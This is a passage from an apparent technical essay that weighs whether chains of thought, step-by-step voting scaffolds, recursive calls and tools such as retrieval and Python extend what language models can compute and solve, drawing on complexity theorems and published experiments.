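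Their experiments nevertheless fit it well. They trained small four-layer networks to write different kinds of chain for mazes that also contained dead ends. Networks trained on full search records, including wrong turns, solved every maze with five junctions. Those trained to write only the shortest path solved none in a single attempt. They apparently couldn't tell the right turn from the others, so they had to guess among three options at the first junction and four at each later one. Their success rate was close to

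$$\frac{1}{3 \times 4^{\,d-1}},$$

which is one in 768 for five junctions. Best-of-n followed the same formula, with a checker that recognised valid paths. An even chance of success would take about 530 short chains with five junctions and about 545,000 with ten, whereas the length of a full search roughly doubles.

The $np$ bound from best-of-n applies here, with a $p$ that falls exponentially as the maze grows. A long chain avoids the problem because the model can recover from a wrong turn instead of starting again.

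Mirtaheri and colleagues also cut the search-trained network's chains to various lengths and compared results at the same total number of tokens. Using fewer but longer chains always gave better results. Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on a smaller maze. They did no better than chance until each chain had roughly a thousand tokens, and voting among shorter chains hardly helped.

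Comparing at equal token counts somewhat favours the long chain, because attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so a token late in a long text takes more computation than one early in a short text. Mirtaheri and colleagues also say in their discussion that once chains are long enough, running more of them becomes a more efficient way to improve results than lengthening them further.

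Results on competition mathematics are less favourable to long chains. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several answers by the same model to the same question. The longest chains were 5.4 to 18.8 percentage points less accurate on average than randomly chosen ones, and on nearly all models and benchmarks the shortest were more accurate. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on several contest problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose with chain length and then fell.

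These comparisons suggest that a scaffold shouldn't simply push a model to write for as long as possible. Every extra step in the maze explores something new, but real chains may just repeat themselves or abandon a correct result. The comparisons don't show that cutting a chain short would improve it. A model that is failing to solve a problem probably writes more before it stops, so a long chain can be a result of failure rather than its cause.

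### How long the chain has to be

The early theorems establish that a long chain is enough, and newer work examines how long it must be. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) study networks in which each attention head reads exactly one position at a time in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. They prove, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that such a network needs a chain proportional to the input length to decide whether a string has an odd number of ones.

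The proof fixes the values of some input bits so that every attention head attends only to fixed bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, some bits remain free, and no token of the chain depends on them. Flipping one free bit changes the correct answer but not the network's output, so the network must be wrong on one of the two inputs. Amiri and colleagues prove similar bounds for multiplication, finding a median, and deciding whether one point in a graph can be reached from another.

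Real attention can average over many positions, so these bounds don't apply to it directly. The odd-or-even problem and multiplication both belong to TC0, and some idealised transformers can solve the odd-or-even problem in one pass. But training rarely finds such solutions for long inputs. In Amiri and colleagues' experiments, small transformers learned the odd-or-even problem on strings of up to 500 bits when they wrote down at least one in about every three intermediate results, but not when they wrote down fewer.

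The necessary length also depends on how efficiently a chain can carry out an algorithm. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the chain simulates a Turing machine, which moves along a tape one cell at a time and can be much slower than an ordinary computer. Li, Svete and colleagues prove in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) that a chain can also simulate a machine with random-access memory, with an overhead that grows only as a power of $\log n$. Sorting a list or finding the shortest route on a map therefore needs a chain not much longer than the number of steps a good program takes.

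### What follows for a particular model

The limits on a single pass hold for every choice of weights, while the theorems about chains show only that suitable weights exist, by constructing them by hand. This difference matters for Cirstea's objection because nothing guarantees that training finds such weights or that a particular chat model has them.

He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the even-shuffle problem, presented as rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. The prompt listed where each rotation led from every orientation, so the model only had to look up one entry after another. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time for 4 rotations and 29% for 8. If its errors were independent, it got each rotation right 86% to 89% of the time. For longer lists of rotations, no model was right more than 7.5% of the time. According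 to the theorems, a suitable transformer with a chain of thought would always be right.

The limits on a single pass concern what happens as inputs grow without bound, so they don't necessarily explain failures on short inputs. Without a chain, the Qwen3 models scored at most 3% even with 4 rotations. Combining 4 rotations in pairs takes two rounds, and these models have dozens of layers, so depth alone can't explain the failure. They did equally badly on two related problems that have a constant-depth solution. Apparently they had never learned to do this kind of task in a single pass, although a network of their depth could.

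Experiments with small networks by He and colleagues pose a similar puzzle. Networks that wrote down only every second intermediate result, or fewer, did no better than guessing. But networks of the same depth could track about 30 shuffles in one pass when trained with a target at every position. The failing networks should therefore have been easily deep enough to combine two shuffles per written token, so the failure probably came from the training.

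*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) proves, for one simplified task, that a transformer trained with a chain of thought learns a multi-step algorithm. The small shuffle networks also learned their task perfectly when the training data spelled out each step. But nobody can write such training data for an open research problem, because the correct steps aren't known in advance.

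Cirstea's objection therefore succeeds against the strict wording of dxu's claim if the base distribution covers only single-pass answers. For some networks, such as the small ones trained on shuffles, a chain of thought raises accuracy from chance to perfect without any change to the weights. However, the theorems do not show that a given model can do research if it writes for long enough.

### Is chain of thought a "one-time trick"?

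The mathematics partly supports dxu's reply that chain of thought is a trick that works only once. Suppose a scaffold without tools makes $n^2$ calls and the model writes $n^3$ tokens in each. The total of $n^5$ tokens is still polynomial, so some transformer could do the same work in a single chain of polynomial length. Such a chain extends what transformers can compute from TC0 to P, and a scaffold with a polynomial amount of computation can't extend it beyond P.

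In a small experiment, Gai and colleagues trained three-layer transformers to simplify arithmetic expressions that took 20 steps to work out, but some of the networks learned to write only the first few steps. A scaffold drew 16 candidates for each next step and used a perfect checker to choose a valid one. Networks that wrote short chains did far better with the scaffold than alone. Networks trained to write 19 or 20 steps did equally well with or without the scaffold.

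But existence proofs don't help dxu's side any more than Cirstea's. A proof that some transformer could do a scaffold's work in one chain of thought doesn't show that a particular model will. The model may stop too early, lose track of its plan or never search. A scaffold can make it keep going, follow its plan and search, even though this adds nothing to what transformers can compute in principle.

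"One-time" is also misleading about length, because using more than a linear number of steps brings further benefit in theory, which dxu was unsure about in a footnote. By Merrill and Sabharwal's bound, an ordinary machine can do anything a transformer can do with a linear chain in roughly $n^2$ steps. The time hierarchy theorem, a classical result, shows that some problems can be solved in about $n^3$ steps but not in $n^2$, even allowing for logarithmic factors. Transformers with longer polynomial chains can solve these problems. This argument doesn't depend on any conjecture about TC0.

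dxu added that a longer chain would soon run into the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. That is a real constraint on a single chain, although a scaffold that saves notes between calls can continue beyond it.

Since that exchange, developers have also got much more out of the chain. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) distinguishes the short chains once obtained by prompting, which followed a single line of thought, from the long chains of reasoning models, which try alternatives and correct errors. Mirtaheri and colleagues reproduced this change on a small scale. They had a network that had learned to write only direct paths through a maze attempt many mazes, then fine-tuned it on those of its own chains that passed the check. After four rounds, its success rate on mazes with three junctions had risen from 21% to 92%, and its chains had become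 longer. The original network had occasionally backtracked out of a dead end, and training made it do so regularly.

Today's reasoning models depend heavily on their chains of thought. When He and colleagues replaced the chain with filler and made the model answer immediately, Qwen3-32B lost 82 percentage points on AIME 2024, and four reasoning models lost 52 to 60 points each on MATH500. Shuffling the chain's sentences made little difference, since the answer was usually still readable, but shuffling its tokens was as harmful as removing the chain.

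This history only partly fits dxu's view. The large gains came from training, which changed the base distribution, and dxu had always allowed for that. But dxu had also treated chain of thought as a trick whose benefits were already visible in the unimpressive output of the time, when most of those benefits were still to come.

A scaffold deserves credit for giving a reasoning model additional steps only if the model's own chain of thought would have ended too soon. The chain may have ended too soon in Huang and Yang's Olympiad experiment, where Gemini 2.5 Pro used almost all of its reasoning tokens on the first draft. A fair test of their loop would compare it with a single chain from the same model, equal in length to all of the loop's calls combined, if the context window allowed one.

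## Scaffolds that store state and check each step

A long chain of thought gives a model more steps, but the model can make a mistake at each one, and its mistakes remain in its input for later steps. A scaffold can instead save each step's result outside the model and check it before the next step. This can raise the success rate far more than choosing among complete answers.

### A task with 1,000 steps

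Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, a model gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. A complete run succeeds with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 4 in 100,000. Best-of-n would need about 23,000 runs on average, or 23 million steps, to produce one correct result, and also a scorer that could recognise it.

Now suppose a scaffold calls the model for one step at a time. It sends the same step in several independent calls, counts the answers, and stops when one answer leads by three votes. It saves that answer and goes on to the next step. In the worst case for voting, all the model's wrong answers to a step are the same, so the vote is a race between two candidates. If $p$ is the chance that a single call is right and $k$ is the required lead, the right answer wins with probability

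$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

To see why, we can take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins and swap the right and wrong votes, so that the wrong answer wins. The original sequence has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the ratio of the right answer's chance of winning to the wrong answer's.

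With $p = 0.99$ and $k = 3$, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps, so all 1,000 steps are right about 99.9% of the time. Each call increases the right answer's lead by 0.98 votes on average (0.99 minus 0.01), so reaching a lead of three takes about 3.06 calls. The whole task takes about 3,060 one-step calls, roughly as much work as three ordinary runs.

Voting can also make up for much less accurate steps, but this takes more computation. The table shows what a 1,000-step task would need to succeed at least 99.9% of the time, with percentages rounded to the nearest tenth of a point.

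| Accuracy per step | Success of one complete run | Lead required | Calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 23,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 in $10^{46}$ | 7 | 9 |
| 60% | 1 in $10^{222}$ | 34 | 170 |
| 51% | 1 in $10^{292}$ | 345 | 17,000 |

These results are far above the $np$ bound on choosing among complete answers. With three complete runs, best-of-n would have at most a 0.013% chance of success. Even if each of the 3,060 calls had produced a complete run, the bound would have been about 13%.

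The bound still holds at each step, where voting makes the right answer only about 1% more likely (from 99% to almost 100%). But the scaffold builds its result from 1,000 separate choices, so the improvements multiply to a factor of about $(1/0.99)^{1000} \approx 23{,}000$. Best-of-n needed 23,000 runs to reach the same factor. The third premise of the argument for dxu's claim, that reweighting with $n$ calls is no stronger than best-of-n, is therefore false for scaffolds of this kind.

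The calculation depends on three assumptions. Someone must know in advance what the steps are and what information each one needs from earlier steps. The model's errors must be independent, so that another call is a fresh chance to get the step right. And at every step, the right answer must be more common than any wrong one. If the model gets a step right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that percentage.

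### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Models that write out the whole solution can usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate soon falls to zero as more disks are added.

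The scaffold used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without a long chain of thought. Each call gave the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold required a lead of three votes. It also discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to contain mistakes.

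Every move was correct. Even one such run is strong evidence that mistakes were very rare after voting, because an error rate above about three in a million would have produced at least one mistake at least 95% of the time. Before voting, the error rate was on the order of one in 1,000 for replies of normal length. At exactly one in 1,000, the chance of getting all of the roughly one million moves right without voting would be about $10^{-456}$.

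Errors were not completely independent. In two separate trials on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, especially when the scaffold kept long or badly formatted replies. One step took 18 votes to settle. In sample replies that got it wrong, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

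Meyerson and colleagues also calculated that voting on longer blocks of steps costs more, because the model must get more steps right in a single reply. With 99% accuracy per step, voting on blocks of 10 steps costs about 9% more than voting on single steps, and blocks of 100 cost 2.7 times as much. Voting on complete 1,000-step runs would cost about 23,000 times as much, so nearly all the advantage comes from checking small steps.

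However, the prompt contained an almost complete solution. The model had to move the smallest disk clockwise on every second move and otherwise make the only legal move with another disk, which a short program could also do. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test execution (carrying out a plan) separately from insight (finding one), and their experiment shows only that a scaffold can make execution extremely reliable.

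### When the wrong answer gets the most votes

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle on which the same kind of voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, a row of $n$ red pieces and a row of $n$ blue ones must swap places by sliding and jumping. With $n = 13$, the swap takes only 195 moves, and the prompt again contained the strategy.

o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time with $n = 11$ when the scaffold chose each move by vote, requiring a lead of three. This fell to 16% with $n = 12$ and zero with $n = 13$. The model was almost always right on most positions, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few. In those positions, it usually chose the right move but miscopied the board, leaving one piece out of a long row of identical pieces. More votes can't correct these errors because the model makes them consistently.

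Pushkin and Abbé avoided many of these failures by changing the prompt. When the votes on a step were split, their scaffold had the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then counted what these predictions implied for the disputed step. Some positions that the model usually got wrong when it started from them were easy when it reached them from an earlier position. With this change, o4-mini solved 56% of the puzzles with $n = 12$ and 76% with $n = 13$. Each solution at $n = 13$ used about 7 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for simple voting.

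Different models also had trouble with different positions, so a vote among several models might help too. A single model's average accuracy per step is a poor guide to whether voting will work. If a model is right on 194 of 195 moves and consistently wrong on the other one, its average accuracy is 99.5%, but voting among its own answers will never solve the puzzle.

### Inputs longer than the context window

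Stored state also helps when a task involves more text than a model can read at once. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a scaffold that stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the model's prompt. The prompt includes only basic facts about the input, such as its length. The model writes code to look at parts of the input, call a language model on them and save the results in other variables. It sees only a shortened version of what its code prints, so its own context fills up slowly.

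*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes such methods with a function that takes everything written so far and returns the part the model can see. In a recursive model, that part is the current subproblem. When the model solves that subproblem, only the answer goes back to the calculation that needed it.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 in their scaffold, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls on parts of the input. One test had questions about 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5 alone scored zero because the documents did not fit in its context window of 272,000 tokens. With the scaffold it scored 91.3%, compared with 70.5% for an agent that repeatedly summarised what it had read. The scaffold gave GPT-5 a new capability only in the sense that the model could access the text.

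A second test, OOLONG-Pairs, is more informative because its inputs of about 32,000 tokens fit easily into the context window. For each question, the model has to classify the entries in a long list and then find every pair that meets a condition. The table gives scores out of 100 that penalise both missing and incorrect pairs.

| Method | Score | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.1 | \$0.16 |
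| Agent with code and model calls, input in the prompt | 28.4 | \$1.11 |
| Recursive scaffold without calls on parts of the input | 43.9 | \$0.69 |
| Recursive scaffold with such calls | 58.0 | \$0.33 |
| The same, with up to three levels of calls | 76.0 | \$0.39 |

GPT-5 could presumably classify a single entry and compare two of them, but it could hardly do the whole task in one answer. Much of the improvement came from ordinary code, since the scaffold scored 43.9 without calling the model on parts of the input. Those calls added 14 points, and further levels of calls added 18 more. With Qwen3-Coder, the scaffold scored 23.1 and extra levels didn't help, partly because that model's code often contained syntax errors.

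### A search made of lookups

Gai and colleagues used complexity theory to ask what a scaffold like this adds in principle. Their example is deciding whether someone can drive from town $s$ to town $t$ on a map of $N$ towns connected by one-way roads. The model only has to answer whether a road runs directly from one named town to another. It can look this up in the map, and the lookup is an AC0 computation, so it is easy for a single pass.

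The scaffold does a breadth-first search. It keeps a list of the towns it has reached and a second list, the frontier, of those it reached in the last round. In each round, it queries the model about roads from every frontier town to every unreached town. Any new towns become the next frontier. When a round adds no new towns, the scaffold checks whether $t$ is on the first list.

Suppose there are six towns and the only roads go from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 6 to 5. To find out whether town 5 is reachable from town 1, the scaffold checks the five possible roads from town 1, using one question per road, and finds town 2. Skipping towns it has already found, it then checks four roads from town 2, three from town 3 and two from town 4. The last round finds no new town, so the search ends after 14 questions and town 5 is not reachable. In general, the search takes at most $N^2$ questions for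 $N$ towns and needs only a few bits of memory per town.

Gai and colleagues prove that if NL is not contained in TC0, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem for all maps on its own, even with a chain of thought whose length grows with $\log n$ for an input of length $n$. They make the usual assumptions about numerical precision and allow the network's size to grow polynomially.

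The proof uses a classical result that very simple circuits can translate every problem in NL into a question about one-way roads. The towns stand for the states of a machine with very little memory, and a road leads from one state to another if the machine can make that move in one step. A transformer with such a short chain can solve only problems that TC0 circuits can solve, so if it could solve the road problem, TC0 circuits could solve every problem in NL. Complexity theorists widely believe they can't, though nobody has proved it.

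So a scaffold can combine answers that are easy for a model into an answer that the model can't produce in one pass, whatever its weights.

### Can training absorb what a scaffold adds?

Developers often try to train a model to do on its own what it does in a scaffold. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) calls this internalization. One of its examples is MAGDi, which turns discussions among several models into graphs of correct and incorrect reasoning steps and uses them to train a student model. The student can then answer without the discussion. If this always took only light fine-tuning, one could say that scaffolds only bring out abilities that such fine-tuning would also bring out.

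Gai and colleagues tested this with very small networks of 0.68 million parameters. One task was to write correctly nested strings of four kinds of bracket (a Dyck language). The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a 5-by-5 grid. The networks learned from correct solutions and then worked inside a scaffold.

On Sokoban, one scaffold used A* search, which keeps a queue of positions and always explores the one that seems to lead to the shortest solution. From each position, it tried only the two moves that the network considered most likely. It solved 99% of puzzles like those the network had trained on and 98% of a second set, most of which had longer solutions. Another scaffold, used on both tasks, had a verifier score each move and sometimes undid the move if the chance of success had fallen.

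They then trained students of the same size on complete records of these searches. Students that started from scratch did worse than the original network without a scaffold, and students that started from the original network did about as well as it did. Neither kind did nearly as well as the scaffold. Twenty times as many records, longer training and different mixtures of data made little difference.

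Larger students did better. Large enough students outperformed the backtracking scaffold on both tasks. With A* search, the gap between student and scaffold shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as the students grew, but no student closed it. Longer chains of thought can also close the gap, as they did in Gai and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

A simpler scaffold was only somewhat easier for a student network to learn. Whenever a verifier found a mistake, the scaffold deleted the last four brackets and the original network wrote them again. On familiar kinds of strings, the original network scored 94.7% alone and 99.6% with the scaffold and a perfect verifier, and the best student scored 97.0%. On strings with unfamiliar proportions of the four bracket symbols, the original network scored 65.0% alone and 87.3% with the scaffold and a perfect verifier, and the best student scored 68.0%.

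The students were at a disadvantage in these comparisons because they had no verifier when tested. On Sokoban, the perfect verifier ran a search to check whether the puzzle was still solvable, which gave the scaffold information that the student had to work out. The A* experiment had no such verifier, but its program stored every position exactly and calculated the distances, while the student had to write all of this out without errors.

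A test with competition mathematics is closer to ordinary use, and it had no verifier. The scaffold arranged calls to Qwen3-1.7B in a tree. Some calls wrote independent solutions, and later calls each combined several solutions into a new one. The largest tree had four branches at each point and three levels below the top, for $1+4+16+64 = 85$ calls. It solved 43.6% of 500 problems, compared with about 31% for a single call.

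Gai and colleagues trained the same model on records of successful runs, so that it would write the attempts and the combined solution in one continuous answer. For small trees, this student model recovered most of the scaffold's gain. As the trees grew, the scaffold kept improving, but the student levelled off at about 36%. Training more parameters of the same model raised its score by only 2.2 percentage points. A student with 4 billion parameters scored higher than the scaffold, but this doesn't prove that it had learned the scaffold's method, because a model of that size is probably better at mathematics to begin with.

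The experiment compares the scaffold with a trained student, so it doesn't show how well a vote among 85 independent solutions would have done. With the model's size fixed, a common form of training captured no more than about two fifths of the gain.

Sometimes the records are too long to train on. Gai and colleagues also tried tree-shaped scaffolds on QED-Nano, a 4B model that specialises in writing proofs. Trees with five to seven calls gave no clear improvement. A tree with 40 calls gave a clear improvement, but a complete record of one run had about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the model's context window.

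### Who does the work

In the road problem, the search program finds the route, not the model. The model could be replaced by a printed table of roads, and nobody would say that the table had learned to plan a journey. The theorem shows that the combined system can do something the model can't do alone, but not that the model has become more capable.

The objection matters less to someone who wants to know whether the system is dangerous, since people would use the whole system. It also overstates what the program contributes. Breadth-first search contains no information about any particular map, and the same few lines of code work for roads, puzzle positions or chemical reactions. In a search for a way to make a compound, for instance, the program would keep the lists, and the model would have to estimate whether each reaction was likely to work. That could take a great deal of knowledge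 that the program doesn't contain.

But a person still had to see that the problem was a search, decide what counted as a step and write the program. If only people can do this, scaffolds can extend a model only to tasks that people already know how to divide into steps. For dxu, this would be a reason to expect little from scaffolds in research.

Some scaffolds let the model decide how to split a problem. In a preliminary test by Meyerson and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini split multiplication problems into smaller ones, and further calls voted on the proposed splits and on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Models also suggested the Hanoi strategy more often than any other when they weren't given one. But multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi are textbook problems, so the models could have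 learned how to split them during training.

Zhang and colleagues' scaffold also lets the model write its own program. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many dependent parts, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% in the scaffold. Its score on the chess problems rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the prompt included hints on how to divide the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. So without help, GPT-5.2 could divide some kinds of problems well but not others.

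Training can also make models better at using the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 records of a much larger model using the scaffold. Qwen3-8B's scores inside the scaffold then rose by a median of 28% on four tasks unrelated to the training examples.

The objection now only limits what we can conclude from these experiments. They show that scaffolds can turn fairly reliable steps into a reliable long task. But because either people supplied the plan or the problem was of a well-known type, the experiments aren't evidence that a scaffold can make up for a model's inability to find the steps.

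### Students with long chains of thought

A second objection is that the theorem covers only single passes and very short chains of thought. Reasoning models can produce much longer chains, and because the road problem is in P, a suitable transformer could do the breadth-first search in its own chain. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a scaffold has any advantage over such a model.

The theorem therefore doesn't count against dxu's narrower claim, which already allowed for chain of thought. It also can't explain why the Sokoban students failed, because they wrote out the whole search, making their chains much longer than those the theorem covers. Their failure is separate evidence about what small networks learn from a certain kind of training, rather than what they could compute in principle.

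A scaffold's practical advantages don't depend on the theorem. On a map with 1,000 towns, a breadth-first search can take up to a million lookups. If a model did the search in one chain, the record could be more than three times as long as GPT-5's context window, even at one token per lookup. The scaffold needs only a short prompt for each question. It can also repeat a doubtful lookup and vote on the answer before storing it. A model working in one chain has to detect its own mistakes, and it would make about 1,000 in a million lookups if its error rate were one in 1,000.

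## Retrieval, tools and feedback from outside the model

Most of the scaffolds discussed so far gave the model only the original prompt and its own earlier text. Many scaffolds also bring in text from outside, such as a web page, the output of a program or a test result. Some of this text contains facts the model could never have worked out. The rest only saves the model work it could, at least in principle, have done itself.

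### Missing information and missing computation

Suppose the random six-digit code from the earlier example first appears on a web page after the model's training has ended. A scaffold without internet access prompts the model for the code. It can call the model any number of times and have it write drafts, criticise them and vote on them.

Let $C$ be the code, $W$ the model's weights, $X$ the prompt, and $Y$ everything the model and the scaffold write. The random draws during sampling have nothing to do with the code, so the code can affect $Y$ only through the weights or the prompt. The data-processing inequality then gives

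$$I(C;Y) \;\le\; I(C;W,X),$$

where the mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits one learns about $A$ by seeing $B$. The weights and the prompt contain nothing about the code, so both sides are zero. The code that the scaffold finally returns is right with a probability of one in a million, whether it makes one call or a billion.

If the model guessed a different code in each of a million calls, one guess would be right, but nothing inside the loop could identify it. The perfect scorer assumed in pass@k would itself be an outside source. With internet access, the model can find the code in one search.

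Now suppose we ask a model for the last six digits of $3^{1{,}000{,}000}$. This answer also has six digits, and a model might do no better than chance at guessing it in a single pass. But the question fully determines the answer. Repeated squaring finds it in 25 multiplications, keeping only the last six digits each time. An even quicker method uses the fact that the last six digits of the powers of 3 repeat every 50,000 steps. Since 1,000,000 is a multiple of 50,000, the answer is the same as for $3^0$, which is 000001.

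The data-processing inequality therefore does not limit a closed loop here, as Huang and colleagues pointed out about self-checking. Nor does it prevent a closed loop from finding a proof that follows from known axioms, however long that takes.

Many real questions fall between the two. For instance, people often use birthdays as codes, so someone's birthday gives a model some information about their code, and more reasoning might help it a little.

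Some outside replies also contain much more information than others. A lock that either opens or stays shut takes about 500,000 attempts on average. If it also shows whether the true code is higher or lower, the scaffold can halve the range each time and needs at most 20 attempts. If the replies contain $b$ bits in total, they can lead the scaffold to at most $2^b$ different final answers, so its chance of returning the right code is at most $2^b/10^6$. The scaffold therefore needs about 20 bits to be certain of the code.

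### Retrieved text

Retrieval mainly supplies missing information. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue informally that a model's chance of producing a retrieved passage without a search falls exponentially with the passage's information content, or how unpredictable it is. This is true of the exact passage, but it exaggerates the advantage of retrieval because the model needs only the relevant fact. If that fact is a six-digit code on a 500-word page, the chance of guessing it is one in a million, which is far higher than the chance of reproducing the whole page.

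A model that can search still has to choose a query, recognise the right page and combine what it finds. In Zhang and colleagues' 1,000-document test, the recursive scaffold clearly beat the agent that kept summaries, although both had access to the same documents. In Zhai and colleagues' search experiment, the agent without extra training solved nearly as many questions within 64 attempts as the trained one, so the model already had most of the skill needed for those questions.

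### Running code

A program that uses only data from the prompt can't add information in the sense of the inequality, because the prompt and the program already determine its output. It can still save a great deal of work.

Lin and Xu set out to prove that tools extend what a model can do. Their model writes text and code, an interpreter runs the code, and the model continues with the output in its context. They define a model's "empirical support" as the set of texts that it produces with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$:

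$$\mathrm{supp}_\varepsilon(p) = \{\,y : p(y \mid x) \ge \varepsilon\,\}.$$

Their first theorem is that, for some $\varepsilon$ and some family of problems, a model's support without a tool is strictly contained in its support with one.

To show that the tool adds something, Lin and Xu use a random oracle, an imaginary device that answers each new query with a random string of $m$ bits and always repeats its answer to the same query. A model without access to the oracle has to guess the string that a model with access can look up, so its chance of writing the same solution is smaller by a factor of $2^m$. This is correct, but as with the six-digit code, the tool helps because it contains a secret string, and a Python interpreter contains none. They mention hash functions such as SHA-256 as a practical counterpart, but the procedure for SHA-256 is public, so a model could in principle work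 through it step by step.

The argument that the tool takes nothing away is that a model with a tool can always choose not to use it. This proves only that every text keeps a probability above zero, which the softmax already guarantees. Suppose a model writes a certain solution 10% of the time without a tool. With a tool, it calls the tool half the time, so the probability of that solution falls to 5%. If $\varepsilon$ is 8%, the solution has dropped out of the support. The theorem asserts only that some suitable $\varepsilon$ and problems exist, so it can probably be repaired, but it doesn't show that a particular model loses nothing.

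Their second argument is more relevant to Python. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while checking them one by one in text takes at least ten million tokens, far more than fits in most context windows. For any token budget, some problems are too large to work through in text, but a program for them still fits.

This argument compares two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, but a model without a tool may be able to use a better one. For example, $3^{1{,}000{,}000}$ can be computed without a million multiplications. The number of tokens the program takes also stays constant only if its input is short or stored elsewhere. Lin and Xu give the example of a system of 1,000 linear equations with 1,000 unknowns, but they count prompt tokens too, so putting its million coefficients in the prompt would use up the token budget.

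### What an interpreter added in mathematics

Lin and Xu then tested Qwen3-8B with and without a Python interpreter on 512 difficult problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level mathematics benchmark. In one attempt, the model solved 51.3% of the problems with Python and 35.9% without it. With 256 attempts, the figures were 82.0% and 68.4%. The model with Python reached 68.7% in eight attempts, about what the text-only model achieved in 256.

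With 256 attempts, about 79 problems (15.4%) were solvable only with Python and about 9 (1.8%) only without it, a difference far too large to be chance. The evidence from the AIME contests is weaker because each has only 30 problems. The model with Python solved 29 in each of two years, and the text-only model solved 27 and 26.

The comparison doesn't isolate the interpreter, though, because the two models also have different weights. Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train the model that uses Python. They label the other curve "Qwen3-8B" and don't make clear whether it shows the original model or the text-only version they also trained. Training alone probably doesn't explain the gain at 256 attempts, since Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without tools tends to lower pass@k at large $k$. The limit of 16,384 tokens per answer may matter more, since in Yang's experiments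 the scores of text-only models rose a lot when they could write longer answers.

Lin and Xu also tested whether Python helped the model only by doing calculations. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far a standard algorithm would solve each problem. Even on the problems rated least suited to computation, the model solved about 9 percentage points more with Python than without it when given 256 attempts at each problem.

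One of their examples suggests how this can happen. A geometry problem asks for how many pairs of whole numbers $(m,n)$ up to 100 a certain polygon exists. The model derived the equation

$$m \arcsin\frac{x}{2} + n \arcsin\frac{1-x}{2} = \pi,$$

then wrote a program that looked for a solution between 0 and 1 for each of the 10,000 pairs. It found 940. A person could count these by hand after noticing that the equation has a solution exactly when one of the numbers is below 6 and the other above it, which gives $2 \times 5 \times 94 = 940$ pairs. The model had the insight to set up the equation, and a brute-force search replaced the second insight.

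In a less convincing example, the model used Python to explore a problem about complex numbers and then gave what Lin and Xu call a rigorous algebraic proof that the answer is $\sqrt3$. The proof assumes that a certain real part is positive, although it is $-1/2$ in the model's own example, and the general claim it derives is false. Pass@k depends only on the final answer, so this attempt would count as a success. Lin and Xu also trained the model to run code earlier. It then ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 didn't measurably change.

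### Scores from tests and proof checkers

A test suite or proof checker returns only a verdict or a score, but it can judge every candidate. When a model checks its own answers, its mistakes as a verifier limit how much the checking helps. A proof checker avoids this limit because it accepts almost no wrong proofs, as long as someone has stated the theorem correctly in its formal language.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system built around such scores. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts to improve, and provides a function that scores any version of the program. In each round, the scaffold puts an earlier program from a database into a prompt, along with other earlier programs and their scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Gemini 2.0 Pro proposes an edit. The scaffold applies the edit, runs the scoring function and saves the result. The database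 keeps a varied set of programs so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. Other methods use even fewer, but they can't be applied recursively to larger matrices, so their savings are less valuable. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

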